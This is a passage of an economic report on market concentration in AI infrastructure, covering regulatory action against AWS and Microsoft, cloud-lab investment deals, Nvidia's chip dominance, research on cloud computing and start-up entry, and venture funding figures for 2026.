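By October, AWS and Microsoft had dropped the fees for leaving and begun linking their data centres to rivals', starting with Google's. According to *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (Stanciuc, 2026), the UK watchdog now wants them to make it easier to manage logins across clouds and to move systems between providers. It will report again in spring 2027 and has not ruled out a formal cloud investigation.

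These measures mostly address the price of moving data, but for many customers the engineers' time costs more. The CMA expects AI coding agents to reduce that work "at least to a degree". If it is right, AI may make it easier for customers to leave a provider, even though it also ties them to that provider's AI services.

The licensing problem led to a separate case. In October 2026, the CMA proposed strategic market status for Microsoft in business software (*Proposed decision*, 2026), with a final decision due by 13 February 2027. The proposal covers Windows, Office, security tools, server software and databases. Stanciuc reports that the authority plans to examine licence terms for rival clouds and whether customers can freely choose AI tools other than Microsoft's Copilot. Microsoft disagrees and says its products, including Copilot, work with those of other companies.

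The question about Copilot matters more to application builders than anything in the cloud decision. A start-up selling an AI assistant for office work can rent its model and servers cheaply and still fail if its assistant cannot read a customer's Office documents as easily as Copilot can.

### Gatekeepers in the European Union

The EU has gone further and imposed binding duties through its Digital Markets Act (DMA), which allows the European Commission to designate a large company as a gatekeeper for a service that businesses need to reach their customers. Kirkwood (2026), in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud*, explains that no cloud company had received this status before because their individual users are hard to count. The usual test requires 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU, but cloud companies sell mainly through business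 contracts. In November 2025 the Commission opened investigations into whether to designate Amazon and Microsoft anyway.

In June 2026, the European Commission took the provisional view that Amazon's and Microsoft's AI tools and partnerships were "a decisive factor in cloud procurement" (*Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026). It also provisionally found that the two companies seemed to keep much of the extra demand from AI within their own ecosystems. Eleven months earlier, the CMA had thought that AI played a limited role in customers' choice of cloud. Both authorities could be right, because the CMA gathered its evidence earlier and AI use has grown quickly since. However, the Commission's announcement gives no figures that would allow a comparison.

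On 8 December 2026 the European Commission confirmed its view that Amazon and Microsoft are gatekeepers in cloud computing under the Digital Markets Act, and gave them six months to comply. The Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* attributes the decision to the companies' size, their leading positions over nearly two decades, and proprietary technology that makes it hard for businesses to switch. Gatekeeper status does not mean that a company has broken the law, but a company that ignores its duties can be fined up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, or 20 per cent for repeated violations.

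Amazon called the European Commission's gatekeeper decision wrong in fact and in law and plans to appeal, according to the Xinhua report *欧盟将两美企列为首批云计算服务“守门人”企业* (张 and 张, 2026). Microsoft objected that the Commission had ignored the growing power of Google's cloud and AI products. Amazon had already argued in June that the designation could discourage investment in Europe, according to the headline of ITPro's *AWS says cloud market gatekeeper designation risks deterring European investment and innovation*.

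Microsoft's objection has some merit for AI. Google is a distant third in ordinary cloud services, but Anthropic has promised to pay Google more than Amazon or Microsoft. A test based on general cloud sales can therefore miss a model developer's most important supplier.

It is also unclear how much the designation will change. Kirkwood points to two duties that fit cloud services well. Gatekeepers must let customers switch between software services they reach through the cloud, and must give customers continuous access to their data in a form they can take elsewhere. Legislators wrote few of the other duties with cloud computing in mind, and the Commission is still investigating whether the DMA suits the sector.

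A separate law, the EU Data Act, limits switching charges at every cloud provider, not only gatekeepers. Since September 2025, providers have been allowed to charge customers who leave no more than their own costs, and from 12 January 2027 they may not charge them at all. Customers who use several clouds at once may still have to pay for data transfers, but only at cost. Because of this law, Microsoft and Amazon had lowered some fees before the British board met.

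None of this helps a small cloud company that cannot win customers. According to Tech Policy Press' *UK cloud regulator opts for voluntary commitments*, smaller providers told the CMA that public contracts were a barrier, and some complained that the largest companies had unfair access to politicians and senior officials.

### Worldwide cloud shares

In the latest global figures, which Kirkwood cites from Reuters, Amazon has about 28 per cent of the cloud market, Microsoft 21 per cent and Google 14 per cent, for a total of 63 per cent. If no other provider has more than 4 per cent, the HHI is at most about 1,570, below the American threshold for high concentration. The British figures are higher partly because they cover infrastructure separately and exclude regions such as China, where local companies lead.

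Specialised AI clouds such as CoreWeave are still small by comparison. Synergy Research Group, which tracks cloud revenue, estimated that they took in just over $5 billion in the second quarter of 2025, three times as much as a year earlier and about 5 per cent of the $99 billion that businesses spent on cloud infrastructure. Given that growth, their share is probably larger now.

Specialist cloud providers are also not fully independent of the large technology companies. Before going public in 2025, CoreWeave disclosed that Microsoft had provided 62 per cent of its 2024 revenue. Nvidia, which supplies its chips, was a shareholder. A start-up that rents from CoreWeave avoids buying from a hyperscaler but may compete with one for the same machines.

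Shares of the general cloud market are a poor guide to who controls the supply of AI compute. A developer looking for 10,000 connected chips has fewer possible suppliers than a company that needs website hosting, and one of the three market leaders may have no spare capacity when another does.

### When investors are also suppliers

Cloud companies have invested in the AI laboratories that buy their services. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Google's parent Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information about these deals. A year later the commission's staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*. By then, the three cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion in the two laboratories.

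The FTC's staff found four main elements in the contracts. The cloud companies received significant equity stakes and, in some deals, a share of the laboratory's revenue. The laboratories had to spend a large part of the investment on their partner's cloud services. The cloud companies also obtained rights to be consulted, some control over decisions and some exclusivity, which varied between deals. Finally, the partners shared computing resources, intellectual property, and financial and technical information.

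Such a deal can be much cheaper for a cloud company than for an ordinary investor. Suppose the company invests $10 billion, the laboratory has to spend $7 billion of that on the company's cloud, and providing the service costs $3 billion. The company has spent a net $6 billion on a stake that would cost an ordinary investor $10 billion. This advantage disappears when cloud capacity is scarce, because the company could have sold the same capacity to another customer for $7 billion.

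Federal Trade Commission staff found that the cloud companies' deals with AI laboratories could make it harder for the laboratories to change cloud provider, reduce other developers' access to chips and engineers, and give the cloud companies sensitive information about a competitor. But the staff did not conclude that any of this had happened or that anyone had broken the law. All five commissioners voted to publish the report, though Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissented from part of it. In 2024 and 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority looked at the same partnerships under British merger law and decided that none qualified for a full investigation.

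Some of the terms changed when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing contracts, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. OpenAI can now use other suppliers, but its Azure commitment will limit how much it can buy from them.

Anthropic's prospectus shows the same overlap with Google and Amazon, which are its investors, suppliers, customers and rivals. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion. Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of Azure capacity that runs on Nvidia chips. Google, Amazon and Microsoft also offer Anthropic's Claude models to their own customers.

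Having three suppliers protects Anthropic from some of the risks that worried the FTC. About 44 per cent of its firm commitments go to Google, 40 per cent to Amazon and 16 per cent to Microsoft, so no single company can cut off all its compute. But the minimum payments make leaving costly even without egress fees or technical obstacles. Anthropic's size also gives it bargaining power with its suppliers that a young laboratory renting a few thousand chips would not have.

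The deals have also helped newcomers. Anthropic and OpenAI needed billions of dollars before they had much revenue, and cloud companies provided it. Any competitive harm would fall on laboratories that found no such partner or that later wanted to leave one. The contracts alone are not enough to show whether either group has been harmed.

### Nvidia and its rivals

Nvidia leads in AI chips by a wider margin than any company leads in cloud computing. Analysts commonly put its share of AI chips sold for data centres at 80 to 90 per cent in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI, counting computing power rather than sales, put its share at just over 60 per cent at the start of 2026. Both estimates can be right. If Nvidia supplies 85 of every 100 units of computing power sold on the open market, and Google and Amazon make another 35 units for their own data centres, Nvidia has 85 per cent of sales but 63 per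 cent of all capacity.

Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips are the largest alternatives to Nvidia's. Google trains Gemini on its own chips, and Anthropic uses both companies' chips alongside Nvidia's, so Nvidia's hardware is no longer essential for building frontier models. AMD sells competing GPUs on the open market. Meituan's use of Chinese processors is further evidence that a well-funded developer can do without Nvidia.

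Smaller developers have fewer practical choices of chips. Many AI programs rely on CUDA, software that Nvidia introduced in the 2000s to help programmers use its chips for general calculations. Moving to another chip can mean rewriting and retuning code, which is easier to justify for a laboratory with hundreds of engineers and billions of dollars of compute than for a team of five. Google and Amazon have rented out their chips mainly through their own clouds, so a developer that switches from Nvidia to Google's TPUs may rely on a competing model developer for both chips and servers.

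Competition authorities have investigated Nvidia repeatedly. The FTC sued in December 2021 to stop it buying Arm, whose designs many other chip companies license, and Nvidia abandoned the deal two months later. French investigators searched its offices in September 2023, and news organisations reported an inquiry by the US Department of Justice in 2024. In September 2025, China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had violated conditions attached to its 2020 purchase of the networking company Mellanox. China was in a trade dispute with the United States over chips at the time, so this is weaker evidence than a finding by a more independent authority.

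By the end of 2025, none of these cases had produced a final decision that Nvidia had unlawfully shut out a rival. The Arm case concerned harm that regulators expected from a merger. Nvidia's high market share is well documented, but it could come from better products, exclusion or both. The cause matters to a newcomer, because better rival chips would erode an advantage based on product quality, but only a change in Nvidia's conduct would remove one based on exclusion.

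### Who got scarce capacity in 2026

A provider that is short of chips has good reasons to favour customers who sign for several years. Suppose one customer offers $2 per chip-hour for three years, while others want the chips for a few weeks at a time. If the provider expects chips on short rentals to stand idle a third of the time, it must charge $3 per chip-hour to earn as much. Lenders also prefer the long contract, because they know who will repay them. Small customers may therefore pay more even if no one is trying to exclude them.

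When demand exceeds supply, hardly any chips stand idle, so a premium on short rentals reflects scarcity rather than idle time. There were signs of this in January 2026, when Amazon raised the price of its short-term reservations of Nvidia chips by about 15 per cent. In most regions, a server with eight H200 chips went from $34.61 to $39.80 an hour. That is nearly $5 per chip-hour, compared with the $1.50 to $3.00 that Denain and Wu assumed for a similar chip on the wider rental market. Part of the difference comes from Amazon's reputation, networking and location, so it is only a rough measure of what small customers lose.

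Large customers also paid more, as Anthropic did for its short-term compute in the third quarter. The main difference seems to have been whether a customer had reserved capacity early, which big companies are better able to do. Newcomers can bid only for the capacity those companies haven't reserved.

Waiting times are harder to document than prices, because cloud companies do not publish their queues. Small customers may wait less. Eight chips for a fine-tuning job can fit into a gap between larger contracts, whereas a follower needs thousands of connected chips in one place for months. Shortages therefore hurt followers most, since they need too many chips for these gaps and usually lack the credit to reserve a data centre.

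Chip shortages also affect application builders through the companies that supply their models. A model developer that runs short of chips can raise its prices, limit requests or reserve its best models for its own products. In August 2025, for example, Anthropic introduced weekly limits for Claude subscribers, mainly to restrain its heaviest users. Switching to an open-weight model only partly protects application builders, because the companies that host these models rent or buy chips in the same market, and a long shortage would raise their costs too.

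## What earlier technologies show about the cost of entry

Companies have been selling access to large language models for only a few years, too short a time to show who survives a change in costs. Cloud computing and chip-making have longer records. Starting an internet company became much cheaper from 2006 because founders could rent servers. But the cost of a leading chip plant has risen for half a century.

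The arrival of cloud computing was close to a natural experiment, in which an event outside researchers' control affects one group but not a similar one. Amazon began renting storage in the spring of 2006 and processing power that autumn. This helped anyone who wanted to run a website but did little for a company developing a cancer drug.

### Start-ups before and after rentable servers

In *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (2018), Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf used that contrast to study 8,961 American start-ups that first raised venture capital between 2002 and 2010. They classed eight groups of industries as "treated", including software, online retail, media and consumer internet services. The untreated industries included drugs, medical devices, semiconductors and energy.

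A simple comparison of the years before and after 2006 would credit the cloud with growth that was happening anyway. A difference-in-differences comparison subtracts the change in the untreated group from the change in the treated group. It takes four numbers, here the approximate count of companies that received a first round each year:

| | 2002–2005 | 2006–2010 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated industries | 375 | 700 | +325 |
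| Untreated industries | 350 | 450 | +100 |

The difference between the two groups' changes is 225 companies a year. The calculation assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the cloud. Nobody can prove that, but Ewens and colleagues found no sign that the groups were diverging before 2006. When they assumed instead that the cloud had arrived a year earlier or later, the effects disappeared.

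The count is less convincing when broken down by industry. The number of new companies a year rose from about 34 to 185 in consumer internet services, but only from 210 to 220 in software, the largest treated group. Cheap servers matter most to websites with unpredictable traffic, so the pattern fits the cloud explanation, but it would also fit a boom in social networks that had other causes.

The evidence on funding is stronger. First rounds in industries affected by cloud computing shrank by 15 to 27 per cent relative to those in other industries, or between $670,000 and $1.3 million. Companies that lasted at least three years raised the same total in both groups. Cloud computing therefore let founders delay large spending until they knew whether customers wanted the product. Dropbox, founded in 2007, kept its customers' files on Amazon's servers until 2015, then moved them to its own,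 which were cheaper at that size.

Being able to wait for a test result before investing more changes which companies investors will back. Ewens and colleagues give the example of a start-up that needs $4 million to test its idea and another $10 million if the test succeeds, after which it has a 40 per cent chance of being worth $100 million. Passing the test makes the venture worth 0.4 × 100 − 10 = $30 million, so an investor breaks even if the chance of passing is 4/30, or 13 per cent. If the test costs only $2 million, a 7 per cent chance is enough. Founders whose ideas have a 10 per cent chance of passing can then raise money, though nine out of ten of them will fail the test.

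The data mostly match this prediction. Founding teams in treated industries became about two years (5 per cent) younger and about four percentage points less likely to include someone who had started a company before. Among start-ups that raised a second round, those in treated industries had gained nearly 20 per cent more in value since the first round than those in untreated industries, though the valuations cover only 1,066 companies. The rise in failures is less certain. Failures rose by about five percentage points for investors active before 2006, but by only about one point across all investors, which could be chance.

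Investors also gave each company less attention, an approach venture investors call "spray and pray". Those active before 2006 became about a fifth less likely to take a board seat in a first round. Two of the three researchers advise and invest in a venture fund that supplied some of the data, so they have inside knowledge of the industry but also a stake in it.

Much like a web start-up in 2007, an application builder that rents a model by the token can test an idea for a few thousand dollars, so many people who could not have raised money before can try. The 2006 evidence suggests that it will still need to raise capital later if it succeeds, perhaps sooner than web companies did, because each request to a model costs more to serve than a web page does.

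Model training resembles the industries where cloud computing did little to lower the cost of starting a company. Ewens and colleagues worried that investors would favour ideas they could test quickly and cheaply, leaving a smaller share of funding for complex technologies. They found that the number of companies funded in these industries did not fall, though their share did. By their formula, an investor who gives a new laboratory $200 million for a first model, with a 10 per cent chance of success, needs that success to be worth at least $2 billion. Only a few investors can make such bets, and they cannot spread them over a hundred companies.

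### Young firms that used the cloud

Ewens and colleagues observed only companies that had won venture capital. Jin and McElheran (2024), in *Economies Before Scale*, used confidential US census data on more than 26,000 manufacturing plants a year from 2006 to 2014, including about 41,300 yearly records of plants no more than five years old. They compared the plants' spending on computing services with investment in their own computers.

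Among young plants, those that spent about 2.7 times as much on purchased services had a 4.9 per cent lower risk of closing, which would reduce the average yearly closure rate from 14.7 to about 14 per cent. The same proportional increase in owned computers was associated with a 4.6 per cent higher risk. Both effects are small, and the one for purchased services barely meets a lenient threshold for statistical significance.

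Productivity gains from purchased services appeared among young plants only after 2009, when cloud services had become reliable enough for ordinary businesses. However, the census category for purchased services also covers consultants, training and older kinds of outsourcing, and Jin and McElheran could not separate cloud services from the rest.

The tests suggest that renting helps by keeping a firm flexible. The gains were larger in industries where demand was hard to predict, and also appeared when an established company opened a plant in an industry new to it. About 70 per cent of the young plants belonged to companies with several sites, so the evidence covers new ventures in general, including those of large firms.

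*Cloud Computing and Firm Growth* (DeStefano, Kneller and Timmis, 2025) studies firms in Britain. Firms already planning to grow may be the ones that adopt the cloud, so the paper uses an instrument, which is something that encourages adoption but has no other connection to growth. The instrument is the introduction of fibre broadband between 2009 and 2014. Fibre reached some telephone exchanges before others, and its speed advantage faded beyond about a kilometre of cable. A firm that happened to be near an upgraded exchange could therefore use the cloud easily, while a similar firm further away could not.

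DeStefano and colleagues found that the cloud added 14.3 per cent a year to employment at young firms between 2008 and 2015, which compounds to about two and a half times as many workers as without it. The average young firm had fewer than 20 employees, so the absolute numbers are modest. Older firms did not grow in employment or sales, and some closed sites. The researchers think, probably rightly, that the estimate applies best to firms that adopted the cloud because fibre arrived.

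Only 17 per cent of the young firms used the cloud, compared with 24 per cent of the older ones. This seems to contradict research summarised by SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, which found that cloud computing appeals especially to small, young American firms. The British sample may explain part of the difference. DeStefano and colleagues left out every company founded after 2008, to exclude firms that might have chosen their location for its broadband. Their youngest firms were therefore at least seven years old by 2015, and the sample lacks companies that started on the cloud. The study shows how renting helps small firms grow, but not whether it leads people to start new ones.

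The finding about flexibility is the most likely to carry over to AI. A young company that buys chips or trains its own model takes on the kind of commitment that was associated with more closures in the American data. But computing of all kinds made up about 0.55 per cent of a young plant's operating costs, while inference can be one of the largest costs for a start-up whose product sends every request to a model. A supplier's price rise or usage limit would therefore hurt the start-up much more than higher server prices would have hurt a furniture maker.

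### When the platform becomes a competitor

Suppliers can also enter their customers' business. Software developers call this "Sherlocking", after Apple built the functions of an independent search program, Watson, into its own Sherlock. Research on phone apps and online shops has produced seemingly contradictory results.

*Threat of platform-owner entry and complementor responses* (Wen and Zhu, 2019) studied Android developers who faced a growing threat that Google would enter their market. The developers cut back innovation on the threatened apps, raised their prices and moved their efforts elsewhere. Wen and Zhu acknowledge that this may have pushed developers into less lucrative areas, but it may also have reduced wasteful work on near-identical apps.

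Google's 2015 release of its own photo app seems to have encouraged other developers to update their photo apps. Foerderer, Kude and colleagues (2018), in *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?*, followed 6,620 apps and found that photography apps became 9.6 per cent more likely to receive a major update than similar apps in other categories. They attribute this to the extra attention that Google brought to photo apps. Larger developers with a wider range of products benefited most.

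Feng Zhu and Qihong Liu found that Amazon tended to start selling products that independent sellers had already made successful. Its entry increased demand for those products but discouraged the sellers from investing further. Jamison, Tęcza and Wang (2023) studied Apple's and Google's app stores and found that Apple's new apps benefited other developers, while Google's took users from them.

Much of the conflict comes from measuring different things. An existing developer may update its app more often because more people are looking at photo apps, while a newcomer decides not to make one. Wen and Zhu measured how developers responded to the threat of Google's entry, before Google had brought them any new customers. Platforms also choose where to enter. If Amazon picks products whose sales are already rising, some of the growth after its arrival would have happened anyway.

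In *Sherlocking*, Leyden (2026) examined 23 cases between 2016 and 2021 in which Apple released an app or built a function into the iPhone's operating system, using similar apps in Google's store as the comparison group. On average, 23 per cent fewer new competitors appeared after Apple's entry, while the number of user ratings for existing apps grew faster, a sign of higher demand. But many of the 23 markets showed no significant effect on most measures, and others moved in opposite directions.

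When Apple built a function into the operating system, the prices of competing apps rose by an average of 65 cents, and the share of free apps fell by 10.3 percentage points. When Apple instead released a separate app that people could choose to download, prices rose by only 4 cents and the share of free apps barely changed. Most of the effect was on the apps closest to Apple's product. Leyden's estimates could be too low if developers who sell in both stores changed their apps in both, because the comparison group would then have changed too.

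The built-in functions are the closer comparison for application builders. If a model developer adds contract search to its chatbot, every subscriber gets it at once, and a start-up that sells only contract search has to offer something noticeably better. A start-up that also manages the contracts, approvals and deadlines overlaps less with the new feature and is probably safer. The Google Photos result is less encouraging for newcomers than it might seem, because the gains went mainly to larger developers.

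A start-up that builds AI applications can replace one company's model with another's and keep its customers, whereas an iPhone app developer can reach iPhone users only on Apple's terms. Being able to switch protects the start-up if its supplier raises prices, but not if the supplier enters the start-up's market or if the customers work inside a platform such as Microsoft Office.

### The venture "kill zone"

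Sai Krishna Kamepalli, Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales argued in their working paper *Kill Zone* (2020) that the prospect of a dominant digital platform buying start-ups can discourage investment in them, contrary to the usual view that high prices for start-ups encourage more people to found them. Because switching takes effort, people may not move to a better messaging app if they expect the dominant company to buy it and add its features to the service they already use. The app then wins few users, so it is worth less as an independent business and has less power to bargain over a sale. Investors who foresee this will not fund the app.

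The evidence came from software companies that Facebook and Google bought for more than $500 million each between 2006 and 2018. In the three years after a purchase, venture investment in similar start-ups fell by over 40 per cent and the number of deals by over 20 per cent, relative to the software industry as a whole.

Critics such as Geoffrey Manne, Samuel Bowman and Dirk Auer consider this too little evidence for a general rule, because Facebook and Google made only a handful of purchases that large. The measure is also relative, so it can fall while investment rises. If investment in photo-sharing companies rises from $100 million to $130 million while investment in all software doubles, the measure shows a 35 per cent fall. A billion-dollar purchase may also come after one company has already won a market, when investors would lose interest whoever owned the winner.

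Tiago Prado and Johannes Bauer (2022) studied several hundred acquisitions by the largest American technology companies and found that venture funding in the same business areas rose temporarily afterwards. Most of these acquisitions were small, so the finding does not rule out a "kill zone" around the largest ones, where investors avoid funding startups. *The entry-deterring effects of synergies in complementor acquisitions* (2024) notes that companies selling on platforms buy one another much more often than platform owners buy them.

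The theory applies only when customers are reluctant to switch and benefit from using the same service as other people. It fits messaging apps well but barely fits models that developers reach through an API. Among AI products, it should apply most to assistants that store a person's history or that whole teams share, where customers may well wait for a large company to buy or copy a newcomer's best feature.

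### Chip plants and the firms that rent them

As the capital needed to make advanced chips has risen over decades, fewer companies have been able to make them. A leading-edge plant cost around $1 billion in the mid-1990s and costs $20 billion or more now. In the early 2000s, more than twenty companies could make the most advanced logic chips, the kind that do calculations. Now only TSMC, Samsung and Intel can. The American manufacturer GlobalFoundries stopped trying to make the most advanced chips in 2018, when it judged that it would not sell enough of the next generation to recover the investment.

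Selling chips without making them became far easier over the same period. TSMC opened in 1987 as a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. Most of its initial funding came from Taiwan's government and the Dutch company Philips. Chip designers that own no factories, called fabless firms, accounted for less than a tenth of the world's chip sales around 2000 and roughly a third twenty years later. Nvidia has been fabless since its founding in 1993, and AMD became fabless when it separated from its factories in 2009.

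Suppose a $20 billion chip plant lasts five years and processes 360,000 wafers (the silicon discs that chips are cut from) a year. The capital cost is about $11,000 per wafer if the plant is always full and $22,000 if it is half empty. A design firm that needs 1,000 wafers could pay $20,000 each and spend $20 million, a thousandth of the price of the plant. The foundry that owns the plant keeps it full by combining orders from hundreds of such firms, none of which could fill it alone.

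Design has become expensive too. IBS, a consultancy, estimated that designing a chip costs about $50 million for the 28-nanometre generation of the early 2010s and more than $500 million for the 5-nanometre generation of 2020. Those figures include software and testing, and a simple chip costs much less. Still, being able to pay a foundry to make their chips did not keep the most advanced processes affordable for small design firms. Many of them use older processes, which foundries keep selling for decades.

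The division of labour is the closest parallel between earlier technologies and AI. Application builders are roughly like fabless chip firms, because they pay a small part of a huge fixed cost each time they buy tokens. Together, their payments help fund the next model.

TSMC promises not to sell chips of its own, so a design firm can hand over its plans without helping a competitor. That trust was a large part of why the foundry business worked. Samsung, which makes both its own chips and other companies', has had a harder time winning design firms as customers. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast with TSMC, all sell products that compete with those of firms that rent their models. The closest equivalent to a neutral foundry in AI is a company that only hosts open-weight models.

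The history of chipmaking is also somewhat encouraging for followers. TSMC started about two generations behind the leaders and overtook Intel about thirty years later. But it had patient state backing and customers who were glad to buy older technology. A four-month-old AI model faces free substitutes almost at once, so a follower in AI has much less time to earn the money it needs to catch up.

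The cost of a chip plant took about thirty years to grow twentyfold. At the 2.4-fold annual growth that Cottier and colleagues measured up to 2023, the cost of a training run would do so in about three and a half years. But a chip manufacturer's knowledge spreads less easily than a model developer's methods, because it lies largely in its engineers' experience and in machines that few companies can buy. That makes it easier to catch up with a frontier developer than with TSMC, even if training costs grow faster.

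### Shakeouts and when governments should act

Many industries attract a large number of firms early on and then lose most of them. American tyre-making is a standard example. It had around 275 producers at its peak in the early 1920s and fewer than half as many about a decade later, as large plants with better methods drove out the rest. *The Life-cycle of Concentrated Industries* (Beraja and Buera, 2026) models this process for industries with a limited number of firms. In the model, many firms enter at first, then a few grow through innovation and most of the others leave, so the industry ends up concentrated.

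Beraja and Buera ask whether and when a government should subsidise small firms to preserve competition. If innovation lets the winners grow much larger, firms are mainly competing for the whole market, and that prize already attracts plenty of entrants. Early subsidies would then largely pay for entry that would have happened anyway. Beraja and Buera therefore recommend waiting, provided that the government commits to do whatever it takes to restore competition if the industry later becomes too concentrated. They apply this analysis to American digital and AI industries using data on venture-backed firms.

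On this view, the dozens of model developers counted in 2026 do not prove that the market will stay open, because industries that become concentrated also have many entrants early on. A later fall in the number of developers would not prove that anyone had shut them out.

The advice to wait depends on governments being able to act later, and that is its weak point. Britain's cloud inquiry took nearly three years and ended in voluntary changes. In 2022, when three companies were left making the most advanced chips, the US government set aside $39 billion to subsidise domestic plants, mostly for reasons of security and supply. TSMC alone spent nearly that much on plants and equipment in 2024. Waiting would be less risky in AI if a late subsidy could buy a new laboratory the chips and researchers it needed to reach the frontier. But money may no longer be enough if the leading laboratories'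 own models are doing most of their research by then.

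## What investment records show about who gets funded

Governments have mostly left the funding of new AI companies to private investors, and several data firms record which companies those investors back. The records cover equity, which is money paid for a share of a company. A start-up usually raises it in rounds, starting with seed money to test an idea and continuing with Series A, B, C and so on as it grows. The records are good at showing where large sums went but worse at counting small deals, which companies often announce late or never. They also leave out founders who asked for money and got none.

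### Why the totals differ

The standard count of US venture investment is the *PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (Stanford, Zheng and Gao, 2026), published by the data company PitchBook and the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the industry's trade body. It covers equity that US-based start-ups raise from outside investors, including individuals and corporations as well as venture funds. The accounting firm KPMG uses PitchBook's data for a worldwide report, while Crunchbase and CB Insights keep their own databases.

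| Source | Coverage | January to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| PitchBook and NVCA | US | $516 billion |
| Crunchbase | World | $679 billion |
| CB Insights | World | $698 billion |
| KPMG | World | $731 billion |

The KPMG figure is the sum of the half-year total in KPMG (2026) and the $170.9 billion third-quarter total in Financial News' *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter* (2026). The Chinese business site Huxiu reports Crunchbase's total, and the Russian newspaper Kommersant reports CB Insights'.

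Small differences in counting rules can change these totals by billions of dollars because a few rounds account for so much of the money. In the first half of 2026, corporate investors took part in 21 per cent of US deals, but those deals made up 83 per cent of the total value. Data firms have to decide whether a chip company's investment in its own customer is venture capital, and when to count money that arrives in stages. For example, Anthropic's $65 billion round in May included $15 billion that investors had promised before the round.

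Monthly figures vary even more. For November 2025, S&P Global's *Value of November VC rounds of funding down month over month* (2025) gives $25.2 billion, while *Startup Funding Continued On A Tear In November* (Teare, 2025) gives Crunchbase's figure of $39.6 billion. Jeff Bezos's AI company Project Prometheus raised $6.2 billion in one round that month, so counting that round in only one of the totals would account for much of a gap that size.

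The label "AI" is even looser. PitchBook applies it to 13 of the 15 highly valued private companies that Stanford and colleagues list, including the payments company Stripe and the betting market Polymarket. CB Insights puts AI at 71 per cent of worldwide funding through September, while International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026) gives a lower share from Crunchbase for the third quarter. These measures differ in the places and periods they cover and in their definitions.

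### A record year for the largest rounds

US start-ups raised $267.2 billion in the first quarter of 2026, more than in any earlier full year except 2021 and 2025. OpenAI raised $122 billion of it. According to Stanford and colleagues' first-quarter *Monitor*, five companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, the driverless-car company Waymo and the data company Databricks) raised 73.2 per cent of the total, and all other start-ups raised $71.6 billion.

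By the end of June the total had reached $412.7 billion. AI companies received 86 per cent of it, and megadeals (rounds of $100 million or more) made up 87.5 per cent. The third quarter added $98.4 billion without another round as large as OpenAI's. NVCA (2026) puts the nine-month total at $515.8 billion, about 44 per cent above the full-year record set in 2021, with 82.7 per cent going to AI.

Smaller deals look very different depending on whether one measures their share or the amount invested. The 2024 and 2025 columns below are half-year averages, calculated from PitchBook's annual totals:

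| US venture funding per half-year | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All deals | $108 billion | $160 billion | $413 billion |
| Deals under $100 million | $47 billion | $53 billion | $51 billion |
| Share going to deals under $100 million | 43.8% | 33.1% | 12.5% |

The share fell by almost three-quarters in two years, while the amount rose slightly. Late reports will probably add a little to the 2026 figure. Rounds have also grown, so some companies that would once have raised $90 million now raise $110 million and drop out of the smaller group. The table is poor evidence that ordinary start-ups as a whole have lost funding, though they have not shared in the boom.

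CB Insights counted $132 billion in funding for OpenAI and $95 billion for Anthropic in nine months. Without them, the worldwide total is about $471 billion, roughly what CB Insights' *State of Venture* (2026) counted for all start-ups in all of 2025. But much of that $471 billion came from other megadeals. In the third quarter, 299 megadeals raised $149 billion, while about 6,600 other deals raised $38 billion.

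### Whether the number of deals has fallen

Dominguez (2026) headlined his newsletter *Global VC Hits $698B Through Q3* with a 23 per cent fall in deal count, which is CB Insights' figure for the third quarter alone, compared with a year earlier. Over nine months, CB Insights' count fell 18.1 per cent, to almost 23,500.

Late reporting probably explains much of the fall. A $5 billion round is reported at once, but a $500,000 investment may become public only when the company raises money again. CB Insights first counted 6,598 deals for the first quarter of 2026, the fewest since 2016. Its later figures imply about 8,600 for that quarter, 30 per cent more, while its estimate of the money raised grew by only about 2 per cent. If the third-quarter count of 6,900 also grows by 30 per cent, it will reach about 9,000, the same as a year earlier. This assumes that CB Insights has not changed what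 it counts.

To deal with this problem, PitchBook estimates how many deals it has yet to hear about. It estimated 9,646 US deals for the first half of 2026, 18 per cent above the 2025 pace. The AI shares that Stanford and colleagues report imply that it had recorded only about 7,500, 8 per cent below that pace. The estimates can be too high. Between its first- and second-quarter reports of 2026, PitchBook lowered its count for 2025 from 17,021 to 16,348.

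CB Insights and PitchBook also disagreed about the number of worldwide deals in 2025. The first recorded a 17 per cent fall and the second a rise, according to GamesBeat's *Global VC deals grew in 2025, thanks to AI investments*. The records support a steady or rising number of US deals better than a fall, but they don't establish the worldwide trend.

### First rounds and small companies

The number of companies raising venture money for the first time comes closest to measuring opportunity. In January 2026, PitchBook and NVCA estimated that first financings in 2025 had nearly reached their 2021 peak. In June, *2026 US Venture Capital Outlook* (Stanford, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) put the 2025 figure at 5,387, 5 per cent below the 5,668 in 2021.

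The June publication projected a record number of first financings in 2026, with more than 7,000 including estimated late reports and nearly 6,000 without them. A month later, the half-year *Monitor* estimated 5,674 for the first six months alone, a pace of more than 10,000 for the year. The June publication had shown 3,501 by the end of May, so June would have needed about 2,200, three times the monthly average. The jump is more likely due to a change in the estimates than to a sudden rush of financings. Even the lowest projection would exceed the 2021 total, but by only about 6 per cent.

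Stanford and colleagues credit the increase partly to AI coding tools, which let people without programming experience build a first product. Large investors have also moved into early rounds. PitchBook's *Q4 2025 Emerging Tech Indicator* found that deals involving the leading venture firms it tracks made up 21 per cent of seed and early-stage investment in 2025, up from 13.5 per cent in 2020–2024.

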